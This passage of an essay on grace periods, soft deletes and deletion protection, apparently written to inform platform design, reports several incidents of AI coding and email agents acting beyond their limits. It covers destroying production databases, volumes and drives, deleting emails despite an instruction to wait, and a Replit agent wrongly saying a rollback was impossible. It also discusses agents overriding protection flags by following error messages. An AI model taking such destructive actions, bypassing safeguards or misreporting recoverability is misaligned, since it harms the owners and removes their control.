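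Azure's purge protection prevents anyone from shortening the period in which a deleted key can be recovered. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault recovery management with soft delete and purge protection* states that once purge protection is on, no one, including Microsoft, can override it or turn it off.

An ordinary S3 lock starts when someone sets it, whereas Azure's retention period starts at deletion. If a company locks a backup in S3 for 30 days and an intruder tries to delete the locked version on day 29, the request fails. On day 31, after the lock has expired, the same request deletes the version immediately and permanently. With a 30-day retention period, the owner of an Azure vault has 30 days after a key is deleted to recover it, however old the key was.

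AWS offers something similar in S3. The customer puts an "event hold" on a file and chooses a duration, such as 30 days. Nobody can permanently delete the file while the hold is on or for 30 days after someone releases it. If the release happens on 1 June, the file stays locked until 1 July. Shortening the duration just before the release doesn't unlock the file sooner, because S3 never moves the date earlier. The hold works like a deletion protection flag with a delay after it is turned off, and during that delay anyone with permission to set retention periods can extend the lock. AWS suggests it for recovering from accidental deletions and ransomware.

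### What a lock costs

A lock that stops every mistaken deletion also stops the ones people want. If an employee stores the wrong file in compliance mode with a ten-year lock, the company has to keep it for ten years or close its AWS account. If the file contains someone's personal data, the company can't erase it when that person asks.

Setting a lock is therefore itself hard to reverse. In S3, anyone who can set a retention period can also lengthen an existing one, and in compliance mode nobody can shorten it. A faulty script could lock an entire archive for decades. AWS suggests testing retention settings in governance mode first, and customers can cap the retention period in the access policy of a bucket, the container that holds the files.

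The drawback is smaller in Azure, where the retention period is at most 90 days. But customers can't change the period after creating the vault, according to Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault soft delete overview*. If they delete a vault and want to use its name again, they have to recover the vault or wait until the period ends.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

In February 2026, an AI agent deleted a production database that had no deletion protection flag. Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another website to AWS. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added that site to the Terraform setup that already managed the DataTalks.Club course platform, although the agent had advised him to keep them separate.

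Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the Terraform state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began to create them again. He cancelled the command when he saw the long list of new resources, then told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those, using AWS's command-line tool.

Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. He didn't notice that the agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. Partway through the clean-up, the agent wrote, "I cannot do it. I will do a terraform destroy." It explained that deleting the resources through Terraform would be cleaner because Terraform had created them. This seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let the agent continue.

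At about 11 p.m. on 26 February, the command deleted the platform's database, network, servers and load balancers. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and rankings. The command also deleted the automated snapshots AWS made of it every night. AWS deletes a database's automated backups in the same region along with the database unless the caller chooses to keep them, but it keeps snapshots the customer made manually.

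Grigorev could see in the event log that AWS had made a backup at 2 a.m., but he couldn't open it. Around midnight he paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. Support staff found a snapshot he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One of its tables had 1,943,200 rows.

AWS says in its instructions for deleting a database that its support team may be able to recover the database for up to six days after the request. RDS therefore has something like a soft delete, but customers can't cancel the deletion themselves and AWS doesn't promise that recovery will work. Grigorev spent part of the wait planning what to do if the data couldn't be recovered.

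Fortune (2026) traced the accident to the setup mistake on the new laptop. Grigorev put more weight on having let the agent run Terraform for him, and on backups that he had never fully tested. He has since made several changes:

- He turned on deletion protection both in AWS and in Terraform.
- He keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, including copies in S3.
- Every night a program restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query to check that it works.
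- The Terraform state is now in S3, so it no longer depends on one computer.
- The agent can't run Terraform commands. Grigorev reads each plan and runs the commands himself.

### What a flag would have changed

With the RDS flag on, AWS would have refused to delete the database, and the automated backups would have survived with it. Terraform might still have deleted the servers and load balancers, so the platform would probably have gone down anyway. But Grigorev rebuilt those parts relatively quickly. With `prevent_destroy` on the database, Terraform would have rejected the whole plan and the platform would have stayed up, as long as the configuration the agent was using still contained the rule.

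According to AWS, the error returned for an attempt to delete a protected virtual machine includes the instruction "Modify its 'disableApiTermination' instance attribute". HashiCorp's *Manage resource lifecycle* reproduces Terraform's message, which suggests disabling `prevent_destroy` or narrowing the plan to exclude the resource. Such messages help an engineer who knows why the flag is there, but an agent trying to finish a clean-up may treat them as its next steps. If its credential allows it, the agent can switch off the flag and repeat the deletion within seconds. Grigorev notes that anyone with the right access can still remove his own new flags from the command line.

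An agent blocked by a deletion protection flag might stop and ask rather than override it. Grigorev's agent did switch to a more powerful command when its first method failed, and SC Media reports that an agent at the company PocketOS responded to a credential problem by deleting a production volume. Neither account describes an agent running into a flag, so they don't show how often an agent would override one.

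The refusal could also have warned Grigorev and the agent that they had the wrong database. If the flag had been set only on the original, the error would have been good evidence that the target was not a duplicate. But Terraform was creating the duplicates from a configuration, and a flag set there would have applied to them too. Switching it off would then have been a normal part of the clean-up.

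Giving the agent a credential that can't change the flag is more reliable. If the agent follows the error message's instruction to turn off the flag, that attempt fails too, and someone else has to decide whether to turn it off. The table compares what it takes to get past each kind of protection.

| Protection | What a mistaken or malicious deletion needs in order to succeed |
|---|---|
| Flag, with one credential for both steps | One extra request |
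| Flag, with split permissions | A second party who switches off the flag, or someone who can grant both permissions |
| Grace period | Nobody cancels before the window closes, or someone has permission to purge early |
| Grace period with purge protection | Nobody restores the resource before the window closes |
| Retention lock (S3 compliance mode) | The retention date passes, or someone deletes the whole account |

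## Choosing the length of the window

A longer window catches more mistakes, but it also holds up every correct action. The following model weighs one against the other. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and it uses five quantities:

- p is the chance that an action is a mistake.
- L is the loss if a mistake takes final effect.
- W is the length of the window.
- F(W) is the share of mistakes that someone notices and cancels within the window.
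- c is the cost of waiting, per second.

The expected cost of an action is then:

pL(1 − F(W)) + cW

The first term is the expected loss from mistakes that nobody catches, and the second is the loss from the delay. Making the window one second longer raises the second term by c and lowers the first by pL times the share of mistakes that people notice in that second. The best window ends when the reduction in the first term has fallen to c.

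Calculating it requires an assumption about how quickly people notice. The simplest is that noticing times are exponential with mean t. This means that someone who has not yet noticed a mistake is always equally likely to notice it in the next second, however long they have already had. The share of mistakes still unnoticed after W seconds is then e^(−W/t). One more second saves (pL/t)e^(−W/t), and setting this equal to c gives the best window:

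W = t · ln(pL/(ct))

The formula holds if pL is greater than ct, the cost of waiting as long as the average noticing time. If pL is smaller, it is best not to wait.

Suppose that one email in 100 is a mistake that costs $50, that people notice their mistakes after five seconds on average, and that waiting costs $0.001 a second. Then pL is $0.50 and ct is $0.005. Their ratio is 100, whose natural logarithm is about 4.6, so the best window is about 4.6 times five seconds, or 23 seconds. The expected cost per email falls from $0.50 without a delay to about $0.03. Gmail's default of five seconds would reduce it only to about $0.19, because people would notice 37% of their mistakes too late.

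Because of the logarithm, the best window depends only weakly on the cost of a mistake. If a mistake cost $500 instead of $50, the window should be only 11.5 seconds longer. Haugen and Crichton proposed a delay proportional to an email's impact score, but if the score measures the likely loss, under this model the delay should increase much more slowly. The average time people take to notice a mistake has a larger effect, and doubling it from five seconds to ten lengthens the best window by 16 seconds. If it were more than 500 seconds, about eight minutes, delaying the email would not be worthwhile.

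### When nobody notices

The exponential assumption implies that people notice every mistake eventually. Suppose instead that they never notice 90% of their mistakes and notice the rest as quickly as before. The best window shrinks to about 12 seconds because it can catch fewer mistakes. The expected cost falls only from $0.50 to about $0.47.

| Window | Cost if people eventually notice every mistake | Cost if people never notice 90% of mistakes |
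|---|---|---|
| None | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 5 seconds | $0.19 | $0.47 |
| 12 seconds | $0.06 | $0.47 |
| 23 seconds | $0.03 | $0.47 |
| 30 seconds | $0.03 | $0.48 |
| 60 seconds | $0.06 | $0.51 |

In the last column, changing the window's length barely lowers the cost, and a one-minute delay is worse than none. But if people noticed 50% of their mistakes instead of 10%, the lowest possible cost would drop from $0.47 to about $0.27. So once a window is roughly the right length, helping people notice more mistakes matters more than adjusting its length.

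Waiting costs much less for a soft delete, because only the purge is delayed. If people take a day on average to notice that a file is missing, and storing it costs a hundredth of a cent a day, the same expected loss of $0.50 justifies a window of about eight and a half days.

The exponential assumption also fails in some cases. When a monthly or yearly job reveals the mistaken deletion of an encryption key, the chance of catching the error rises linearly with the length of the window until the window covers the job's full cycle. Each extra day up to that point saves the same amount, so the best window is either the full cycle or no window at all.

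### Slips and planning errors

How soon people notice an error depends on what kind it is. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason classifies errors by what the person intended. In a slip, the action does not go as planned, as when a doctor writes 5 milligrams on a prescription instead of 0.5. In a lapse, the person forgets something, as when a nurse gives a dose late. Reason uses the word "mistake" only when the plan itself was wrong, as when a doctor uses the wrong formula to adjust a dose. "Planning error" is a clearer name for this, since most people call all three kinds mistakes.

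Someone who makes a slip can see that the result differs from what they intended. A planning error gives no such sign at first, because the person did what they intended. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) explains that people detect planning errors only when the consequences appear. For example, a driver who expects light traffic on the freeway discovers the error on reaching the traffic jam.

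Leggett's email to the wrong Larry was probably a slip, and a few seconds might be enough to catch one like it. Atlassian's engineers made a planning error when they ran their script on IDs they believed to be correct. They could have looked at the screen for an hour without seeing the error, which customers noticed instead.

*Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) found a similar difference in aircraft incident reports. Few reports described slips, apparently because pilots corrected them before they became dangerous enough to report. Most lapses and planning errors required an air traffic controller to step in. The evidence about slips is indirect, and the reports leave out errors that nobody noticed, so they probably make detection look easier than it is.

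Office workers seem to detect most of their errors eventually. *Error-Detection, Task Characteristics, and Some Consequences for Software-Design* (1994) combined a field study of computer users with two laboratory experiments on word processing. People detected 96.5% of the errors in the field study and a smaller share in the experiments, and they had more trouble with errors in complex tasks. Half of all the errors were ones that only the users could detect, presumably because detecting them required knowing what the user intended. The computer helped to detect at most 22%.

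Errors take time to handle even when people detect them. *Error handling in office work with computers*, by Brodbeck, Zapf and colleagues, analysed 1,155 errors made by 198 clerical workers in Germany. The workers spent about 10% of their computer time dealing with errors. The model leaves out this time because it assumes that a cancelled action causes no loss.

None of these figures gives the share of errors that people notice within five seconds, 30 seconds or an hour, which is what F(W) requires. A rate of 96.5% would be excellent if people noticed within seconds, but it would prevent few email mistakes if they noticed the next day. Suppose half of all errors are slips, which people notice after five seconds on average, and half are planning errors, which they notice after a day. With the other numbers unchanged, the best window for an email is about 20 seconds, the same as if nobody ever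 noticed the planning errors. Waiting a day would cost $86 per email to prevent an expected loss of $0.25.

### A ten-second delay on Facebook

In the summer of 2012, Wang, Leon and colleagues tested a posting delay with Facebook users (*Privacy Nudges for Social Media*). Their browser extension held each post or comment for ten seconds after the user clicked "Post". During the countdown, the user could cancel or edit the post, or click "Post now" to skip the wait. A message told users about the delay as soon as they began to type.

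Twenty-one people completed the study. Seven had the plain countdown. Eight had a countdown and a comment on how positive or negative the post might seem, and six had no countdown but saw pictures of people who could read the post. All of them used ordinary Facebook for about 11 days and then the new version for about 12.

Some people did reconsider. One man typed "God damn. That's so cool man" and changed it to "Wow." Another toned down angry posts and corrected typing errors, but he also said he sometimes cancelled a post he didn't need to make rather than wait for the countdown. A cancellation therefore doesn't prove that the delay helped someone catch a mistake, since some people may just be impatient.

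The seven people with the plain countdown made 249 posts in the first period and 108 in the second, according to Wang and colleagues' counts for each person. Most of the drop came from one man, who went from 114 posts to 17. He said the delay made him realise that several posts were unnecessary, but he also complained that a fault in the extension was "eating" his posts. The researchers ran no statistical tests and did not claim that the delay caused the changes.

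Their next trial, published in 2014, had 28 participants and lasted six weeks. In the slides *Conducting Usable Security Studies*, Cranor, one of the researchers, describes how they combined the countdown with reminders of who would see the post. The combination encouraged some people to stop and think, but others disliked it. It was still difficult to measure a significant change in behaviour with so few people.

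Regret is too rare to measure reliably in trials of this size. If 1% of posts are regrettable, the 108 posts that people made with the plain countdown would include only about one. The pilot study also used only a ten-second delay, so it cannot show whether five or 30 seconds would have worked better. Wang and colleagues suggest that later studies vary the delay or let users set it themselves.

### Making someone notice

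People who have made a planning error still believe in the plan, so showing them a countdown may not help. Notifying someone else is more likely to help. The air traffic controllers in Alexander's reports could catch errors that pilots missed, presumably because the controllers had their own idea of what each aircraft should be doing.

A second person usually needs a longer window. Suppose a message goes to a colleague who catches 90% of mistakes but takes two minutes on average. With the other numbers as before, the best window is about 160 seconds and the expected cost is about $0.33, compared with $0.47 when the sender notices only 10% of mistakes and nobody else looks. The saving of about $0.14 would hardly pay for the colleague's time. If a mistake cost $5,000, however, notifying the colleague would save about $39 per action, and the best window would be about 12 minutes. It therefore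 makes sense to involve a second person only when a mistake would be expensive.

The second person has to understand what is about to happen and be able to stop it. Beanstalk's creators saw the malicious proposal a day in advance but did not check what it would do. Compound's members recognised a proposal as malicious but could not cancel it.

A message may also arrive when its recipient is busy. A list of pending actions, such as Outlook's outbox, stays visible until the actions take effect, so someone can find an error without having seen the original notice. Alexander found that most lapses were noticed incidentally, during routine checks of the aircraft's settings and performance. A list allows the same kind of check on pending actions. It may also reveal an error that no single entry shows. Each of Atlassian's deletions followed a standard procedure, but a list of 883 customer sites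 awaiting deletion would probably have alarmed anyone who opened it.

A third method is an alarm that goes off when something tries to use a resource that is pending deletion, like the one AWS describes for encryption keys. The alarm can catch a mistake nobody suspected, because the mistake itself makes the request fail. But the system has to make the resource unusable during the window. This can't work for an email, because nobody tries to use a message they have not received.

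People stop paying attention to notices that appear too often. Cranor describes an experiment in which 872 people dismissed as many pop-up windows as they could in a limited time, while researchers tested whether they noticed a change in the text. Only 14% of those who saw the plain version noticed the change immediately, compared with 59% of those who saw a version that used animation to draw attention to the text and made them wait before continuing.

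In a follow-up experiment, that advantage shrank as people saw more pop-ups. Versions that required them to move the mouse over the important words, or to type them, stayed effective. A likely reason is that people can wait out a delay without reading. These delays came before the user's decision, as in a confirmation prompt, so they are only a rough guide to how people treat an undo link.

One remedy is to interrupt people less often. Twitter showed a prompt only when someone was about to send a potentially offensive reply, and let them edit, delete or send it. This spares most users the interruption, but the software has to detect the risky cases. In the Facebook pilot, several people complained that the software's comments on their posts missed sarcasm or context.

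### Domain tasting

In the model, people cancel only their mistakes. But if cancelling is free and the action is useful until it is cancelled, some people will order things they don't intend to keep.

This happened with internet domain names. Companies called registrars sell the names, and a registry runs each ending, such as .com or .org. Under the rules of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the system, a registrar could delete a new name within five days and get back the full fee it had paid the registry. *GNSO Final Report on Domain Tasting* (Gasster, 2008) lists the legitimate uses of this grace period, including correcting typing errors and dealing with fraud.

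Speculators used the grace period to test which domain names were profitable. They registered huge numbers of names, put advertisements on the websites, kept the names that earned enough money, and returned the rest for a refund. This practice, known as domain tasting, increased sharply from early 2005, and a very small number of registrars made most of the deletions. Business users complained that tens of millions of names were unavailable at any given time, and trademark owners complained that many of the names were misspellings of their brands.

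The registry for .org acted first. In June 2007 it began charging registrars $0.05 per deletion if they deleted more than 90% of their new names during the grace period. Deletions fell from 2.4 million in May to 152,700 in June. A representative of the registry said that two companies had done most of the tasting and that both stopped because of the fee.

ICANN introduced a charge of its own in July 2008. It let each registrar delete a number of names for free, equal to 10% of its net new registrations that month or 50 names, whichever was greater. Beyond that, each deletion cost $0.20. From April 2009, registrars lost the full price of the registration, at least $6.75, for each excess deletion under most endings. ICANN's *The End of Domain Tasting* gives the number of deletions across all endings:

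| Month | Charge per excess deletion | Deletions |
|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | None | 17,668,750 |
| July 2008 | $0.20 | 2,785,605 |
| April 2009 | $6.75 or more | 58,218 |

The total fell by 84% in the first month and by 99.7% over the whole period. ICANN's *Final Status Report to the GNSO Council on AGP Limits Policy Implementation* (2011) credits the 99.7% drop to the policy that took effect in April 2009, but most of the drop came with the $0.20 charge nine months earlier. Other causes may have contributed, but the fees are the most likely explanation. In June 2008, a year after its own fee began, .org had only 35,052 deletions, while .com, which still had no charge, had 15.7 million.

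Such a small charge worked because tasting was profitable only in bulk. In ICANN's example, a registrar registers 1,000 names in a month and deletes 300. That leaves 700 net registrations, so 70 deletions are free and the other 230 cost $46 at $0.20 each, or $1,552.50 at $6.75. Someone who had misspelled a single name could still get a refund. That would have been impossible if ICANN had abolished the grace period, as some critics wanted.

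Domain tasting was also possible because a new name worked immediately and only the payment was reversible, which gave speculators five days to measure visitors. If names had started working only after the five days, speculators would have had nothing to test, but honest customers would have had to wait for their websites. Undo Send is not prone to this misuse, because an email has no effect on anyone until the window closes.

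### Whether undo makes people careless

People might also check their work less carefully because they know they can undo it, which would raise p, the chance in the model that an action is a mistake. How much that matters depends on how many mistakes people notice. If they notice only 10%, the benefit of a 12-second window is so small that an increase in mistakes from 1% to about 1.07% of actions would cancel it. If they eventually notice every mistake, a 23-second window would remain worthwhile until about 95% of actions were mistakes, ignoring the trouble of cancelling and redoing them.

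There is little evidence on whether undo has this effect. Two of the people with the plain countdown in the Facebook pilot came to use the ten seconds to review their posts, and one clicked "Edit" several times to improve her wording. They may have been adding a new check, or postponing one they used to make before clicking. Wang and colleagues counted edits, cancellations, posts and sensitive topics, none of which shows how carefully people wrote before clicking. Postponing the check does no harm as long as the window is always there, but it would be risky for someone who switches to a program without one.

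Some participants in the pilot said they began to ignore the notices after several days. Those who described this in interviews meant the pictures and the comments on their posts, not the countdown. A warning is less useful when people ignore it, but that doesn't show people made more errors because they felt protected. The drone study by Cummings and Mitchell comes closer to showing this, but its evidence that a veto made operators complacent was weak.

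An email service could test whether a longer window makes users careless by giving one to a randomly chosen group. A rise in cancellations would not settle the question, because users might be making more mistakes or just have more time to notice them. The service would also have to compare how many faulty messages each group tried to send, for example by counting cancelled messages that users corrected and resent, plus later emails that apologised for an error.

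## What changes when an AI agent takes the action

Designers of grace periods usually picture a person who clicks a button, sees the result and may regret it. An AI agent often sends commands through an API while its owner is doing something else. In April 2026 an agent deleted a company's production database this way, although the cloud provider gave the same deletion a 48-hour grace period when requested through its website.

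### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its database on a volume (a virtual disk attached to a server) at the cloud provider Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

An agent in the coding program Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, which is used for testing. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume. It found the access token it needed in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single command, `volumeDelete`, with the ID of the production volume. According to Crane, the deletion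 took nine seconds.

The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April. LatestLY (2026) dates Crane's post to 25 April, and Crane wrote in it that the deletion happened the previous afternoon. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date as Friday, 25 April, but 25 April was a Saturday.

If someone had deleted the volume on Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems, Railway would have held the deletion for 48 hours. Railway (2025) introduced this delay for whole projects in March 2025, after many customers had asked it to restore projects they had deleted by mistake, and extended it to volumes in August. But the API, through which programs send commands, still deleted volumes immediately. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers'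 scripts relied on the API to carry out any command from an authenticated caller.

A customer had lost data through the same gap 11 days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) reported using the API to delete one of two conflicting volumes and picking the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. The gap therefore put anyone who used the API at risk, and at least one employee knew about it before the agent's mistake drew attention to it.

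### Two accounts of the backups

Crane wrote that the deletion also destroyed the volume's backups, because Railway stored them in the volume itself. The most recent backup he could restore was three months old. Railway's documentation includes a warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

Abdelwahab instead says the deletion spread to the backup records and made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre. He doesn't say which copy Railway used to recover the database. Crane may have been right about the backups he could see and unaware of the others.

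For more than 30 hours, Railway could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Meanwhile, he restored the old backup, but it lacked three months of reservations. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). As with DataTalks.Club two months earlier, the recovery depended on a copy that the customer could neither see nor restore.

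A 48-hour window would almost certainly have spared PocketOS most of this. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so he would have had nearly two days left to cancel it. His customers would still have had a short outage, because a volume pending deletion is unusable.

### What Railway changed

Within days, Railway extended its 48-hour wait to deletions made through the API, as its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced. It also began to delay the deletion of backups. When someone deletes a volume, Railway emails the workspace's administrators a link to restore it, according to a support reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026). When alfer-svg (2026), in *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, asked for a volume to be removed immediately, Railway's support bot answered that even staff could not shorten the wait.

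The new window let customers restore a deleted volume for 48 hours but did not cover wiped volumes, as a customer who had replaced a production volume in May learned (muckenhammer-create, 2026, *Production Data Loss*). Wiping keeps the volume and erases its contents. A person or an agent trying to repair a faulty database might well choose it because it sounds less drastic than deletion.

The API's response also left out the delay. In August 2026 a customer, meirelon, complained in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that the API and the command-line tool both reported a volume as deleted while it still appeared in the list. Meirelon took this for a fault and tried five ways of deleting a volume that was already waiting to be purged. The dashboard didn't show the volume because it displays each volume on the card of the service that uses it, and this one had no service. The option to cancel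 the deletion appeared only in the email. Meirelon suggested that the API's response should include that the volume is queued for deletion and retained for 48 hours.

An agent that receives the same misleading answer could also repeat the command or try a more destructive one. If it then wiped the volume, a deletion that someone could have cancelled would become permanent.

### Deletions that skip the Recycle Bin

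Agents often bypass grace periods unintentionally because they use commands and APIs more than buttons. In late 2025, Google's coding tool Antigravity erased a Greece-based photographer's entire D: drive, according to the OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025). TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* reports that the agent had misinterpreted a request to clear a cache. The user had turned on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking.

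The agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, which tells Windows to remove everything on the drive. A report in the AI Incident Database points out that the `/q` option suppresses the request for confirmation. Like `rm`, the command also bypasses the trash folder (the Recycle Bin in Windows), as Techlomedia's *Google’s Antigravity AI wiped a full drive* notes. The user discovered the empty drive quickly, so he could have restored his files from the Recycle Bin had they gone there. He was unable to recover them, although Slashdot reports that he had most of them on another drive.

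A person who typed the same command would also have lost the files, but people tidying a disk usually drag folders to the Recycle Bin instead. Protection that exists only in the graphical interface therefore covers most of what ordinary users do but little of what their agents do.

### What the agent does after the mistake

Leggett built Undo Send because people often notice an error just after they click. Railway argues in its changelog that agents do not even hesitate before acting: "A human hesitates before a bad command. An agent calls the next tool." Abdelwahab adds that people stop and ask for help when they realise they have made a mistake, while agents tend to continue and may make things worse. Neither Railway nor Abdelwahab gives figures for these claims.

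The incidents support the claim only partly. The PocketOS agent did respond to a minor problem with a much larger action. When Crane asked it to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. A language model composes such an explanation afterwards, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, but it does show that an agent can describe its error when asked. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum about a similar erasure of a C: drive, the agent reviewed its command and identified a syntax error that had made it delete the wrong folder.

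Recognising an error helps only if the agent then avoids making recovery impossible. Techlomedia reports that the agent in the D: drive case tried to recover the project files itself and probably overwrote some data. Techlomedia is a small site and gives little evidence for this, but the danger is real because new files can overwrite the data of deleted ones. People also compound their mistakes, as meirelon's five attempts show, but an agent can do so faster and without anyone seeing the first mistake.

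An agent may also misinform its owner about whether recovery is possible. According to Fortune (2025), a coding agent from the company Replit deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's production database in July 2025, during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent any changes. Lemkin wrote that Replit had told him a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, was impossible because all versions of the database were gone. He tried one anyway, and it worked. The Stack (2025) quotes documentation stating that a rollback includes database changes.

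A rollback restores a stored copy, so Lemkin did not depend on a grace period. With one, he could have run into the same problem, since a person who believes the data is gone has no reason to look for a way to cancel the deletion. The published accounts don't establish whether the agent deliberately deceived him or was simply wrong, but either way the platform has to tell the owner directly what is pending and how to restore it, rather than leave this to the agent. According to LatestLY (2025), Replit's chief executive responded by separating development databases from production ones, which makes such a deletion less likely but doesn't notify anyone when one happens.

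### Trying to stop an agent

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails in her inbox to delete or archive, and to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program condenses earlier parts of a session that no longer fit in the model's working memory. The agent lost her instruction to wait and began deleting emails.

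Yue could not stop the agent from her phone. 3DTested's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports she twice ordered it to stop, in different words, before she ran to the computer it was on and ended its processes. Some commenters told her that OpenClaw has a built-in response to the plain message "stop". According to Windows Central, the agent had deleted hundreds of emails by the time she reached the computer, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them.

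Speed mattered more here than at PocketOS. A single command deleted the PocketOS volume, and a person could have sent it just as quickly. Yue was watching a long series of deletions and could have limited the damage if the agent had worked at a human pace.

Her emails may have had a grace period, such as the 30 days that Gmail keeps deleted messages in the trash. It isn't clear from the accounts of the incident which mail service she used, whether the agent moved the messages to the trash, or whether she got them back. If the agent did move them to the trash, she didn't need to run, because she could have restored them later from any device.

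Her instruction to wait was an approval step, but it existed only in the agent's session and was lost when the program condensed it. The PocketOS agent also had written rules, but the one it quoted afterwards only prohibited destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. It didn't mention cloud volumes. A delay enforced by the mail service or cloud provider works whether or not the agent remembers or understands an instruction.

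### How many agent actions are irreversible

Most agent actions seem reversible. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), McCain and colleagues took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through Anthropic's API. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file or sending a message. Claude, Anthropic's own model, assessed each call in context and judged 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, irreversible. The researchers give the example of sending an email to a customer.

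At that rate, an agent would take 0.8 irreversible actions per 100 tool calls on average. The real number surely varies a lot. An agent that edits code may take none in a week, while one that answers customers may take one every few minutes.

The estimate has several weaknesses. Claude classified the tool calls, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. They could not tell real actions from tests, and they saw only agents that run on Anthropic's models. Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to agents that make many small edits, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, so the share is probably higher among agents that mainly deal with customers or payments.

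A tool call also seldom shows what the receiving system will do with it. The agent's `volumeDelete` command was irreversible for a PocketOS engineer on 24 April, but a week later the same command would have started a 48-hour grace period. Anyone judging the command from its text alone would have had to guess whether it could be undone. This also means that platforms can lower the share of irreversible actions without any change to the agents.

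Anthropic's data also suggest how long an agent's action might go unseen. The median turn in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. Gmail's longest undo window is 30 seconds, so if an agent sent an email at the start of a typical turn, the window would close before the agent had finished. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn.

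Users also approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring and stepping in, and it argues against rules that would require approval for every action. A grace period suits users who work this way if it lasts until they next check on the agent.

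### Rules for platforms

A platform should apply the same delay to every operation that can cause the same loss, including related ones such as wiping a volume or deleting its backups. The delay should apply whether the request comes through the dashboard, the API or the command line. *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*, from the computer vision tools company Roboflow, describes a change of this kind. Items deleted through any of these three routes now go to a trash folder for 30 days. The practice is far from universal. Akamai's *Delete a volume*, documentation for another cloud provider's API, warns that deleting a volume cannot be undone.

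The drawback is that scripts that create and delete many temporary resources now have to wait for their deletions to finish. In its support replies, Railway mentions the 48-hour wait only for volumes that hold data, so it may delete empty ones immediately. That would be a sensible exception, since an empty volume has no data to recover.

The agent should not be able to permanently delete anything before the grace period ends. Roboflow lets customers empty the trash immediately, and an agent told to clean up might do so right after deleting something, although customers can restrict who can delete and restore each type of item. Railway's window is safer in this respect because nobody can shorten it, but a customer who needs data gone today also has to wait.

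The reasons for withholding the right to cancel from an agent are weaker, since an agent that can cancel could undo its own error as soon as it notices it. But it could also cancel a deletion that a person wants, such as one that removes a leaked encryption key or personal data a customer has asked to have erased. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent ask for a cancellation and have a person confirm it.

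These restrictions depend on the agent's credentials. Crane complained that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but the setup screen didn't make the choice clear. A token limited to staging presumably would not have worked on the production volume. Crane thought he had created a token that could only manage domains, but neither man describes an option to limit a token to one type of operation.

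Crane also wanted platforms to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as one sent by text message. That requirement would have kept PocketOS online, whereas a soft delete would have taken it down until he restored the volume. But like any approval step, it needs someone's attention every time, which seems worthwhile for a production database but excessive for a test volume that an agent created an hour earlier.

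Finally, the platform should notify a person through a channel that the agent doesn't control. Railway's restoration email meets this condition only if the agent has no access to the administrator's mailbox. An agent clearing out an inbox, as Yue's did, could delete the notice. A list of pending deletions on the dashboard would give the person a second way to learn of the deletion, as long as it included volumes with no service attached.

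The window also has to be long enough for someone to read the notice. The PocketOS volume disappeared on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday afternoon. Crane noticed within minutes, but a company that closes for the weekend might have found the email on Monday morning, after the link had expired.

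## Holding an agent's outside effects until its task is checked

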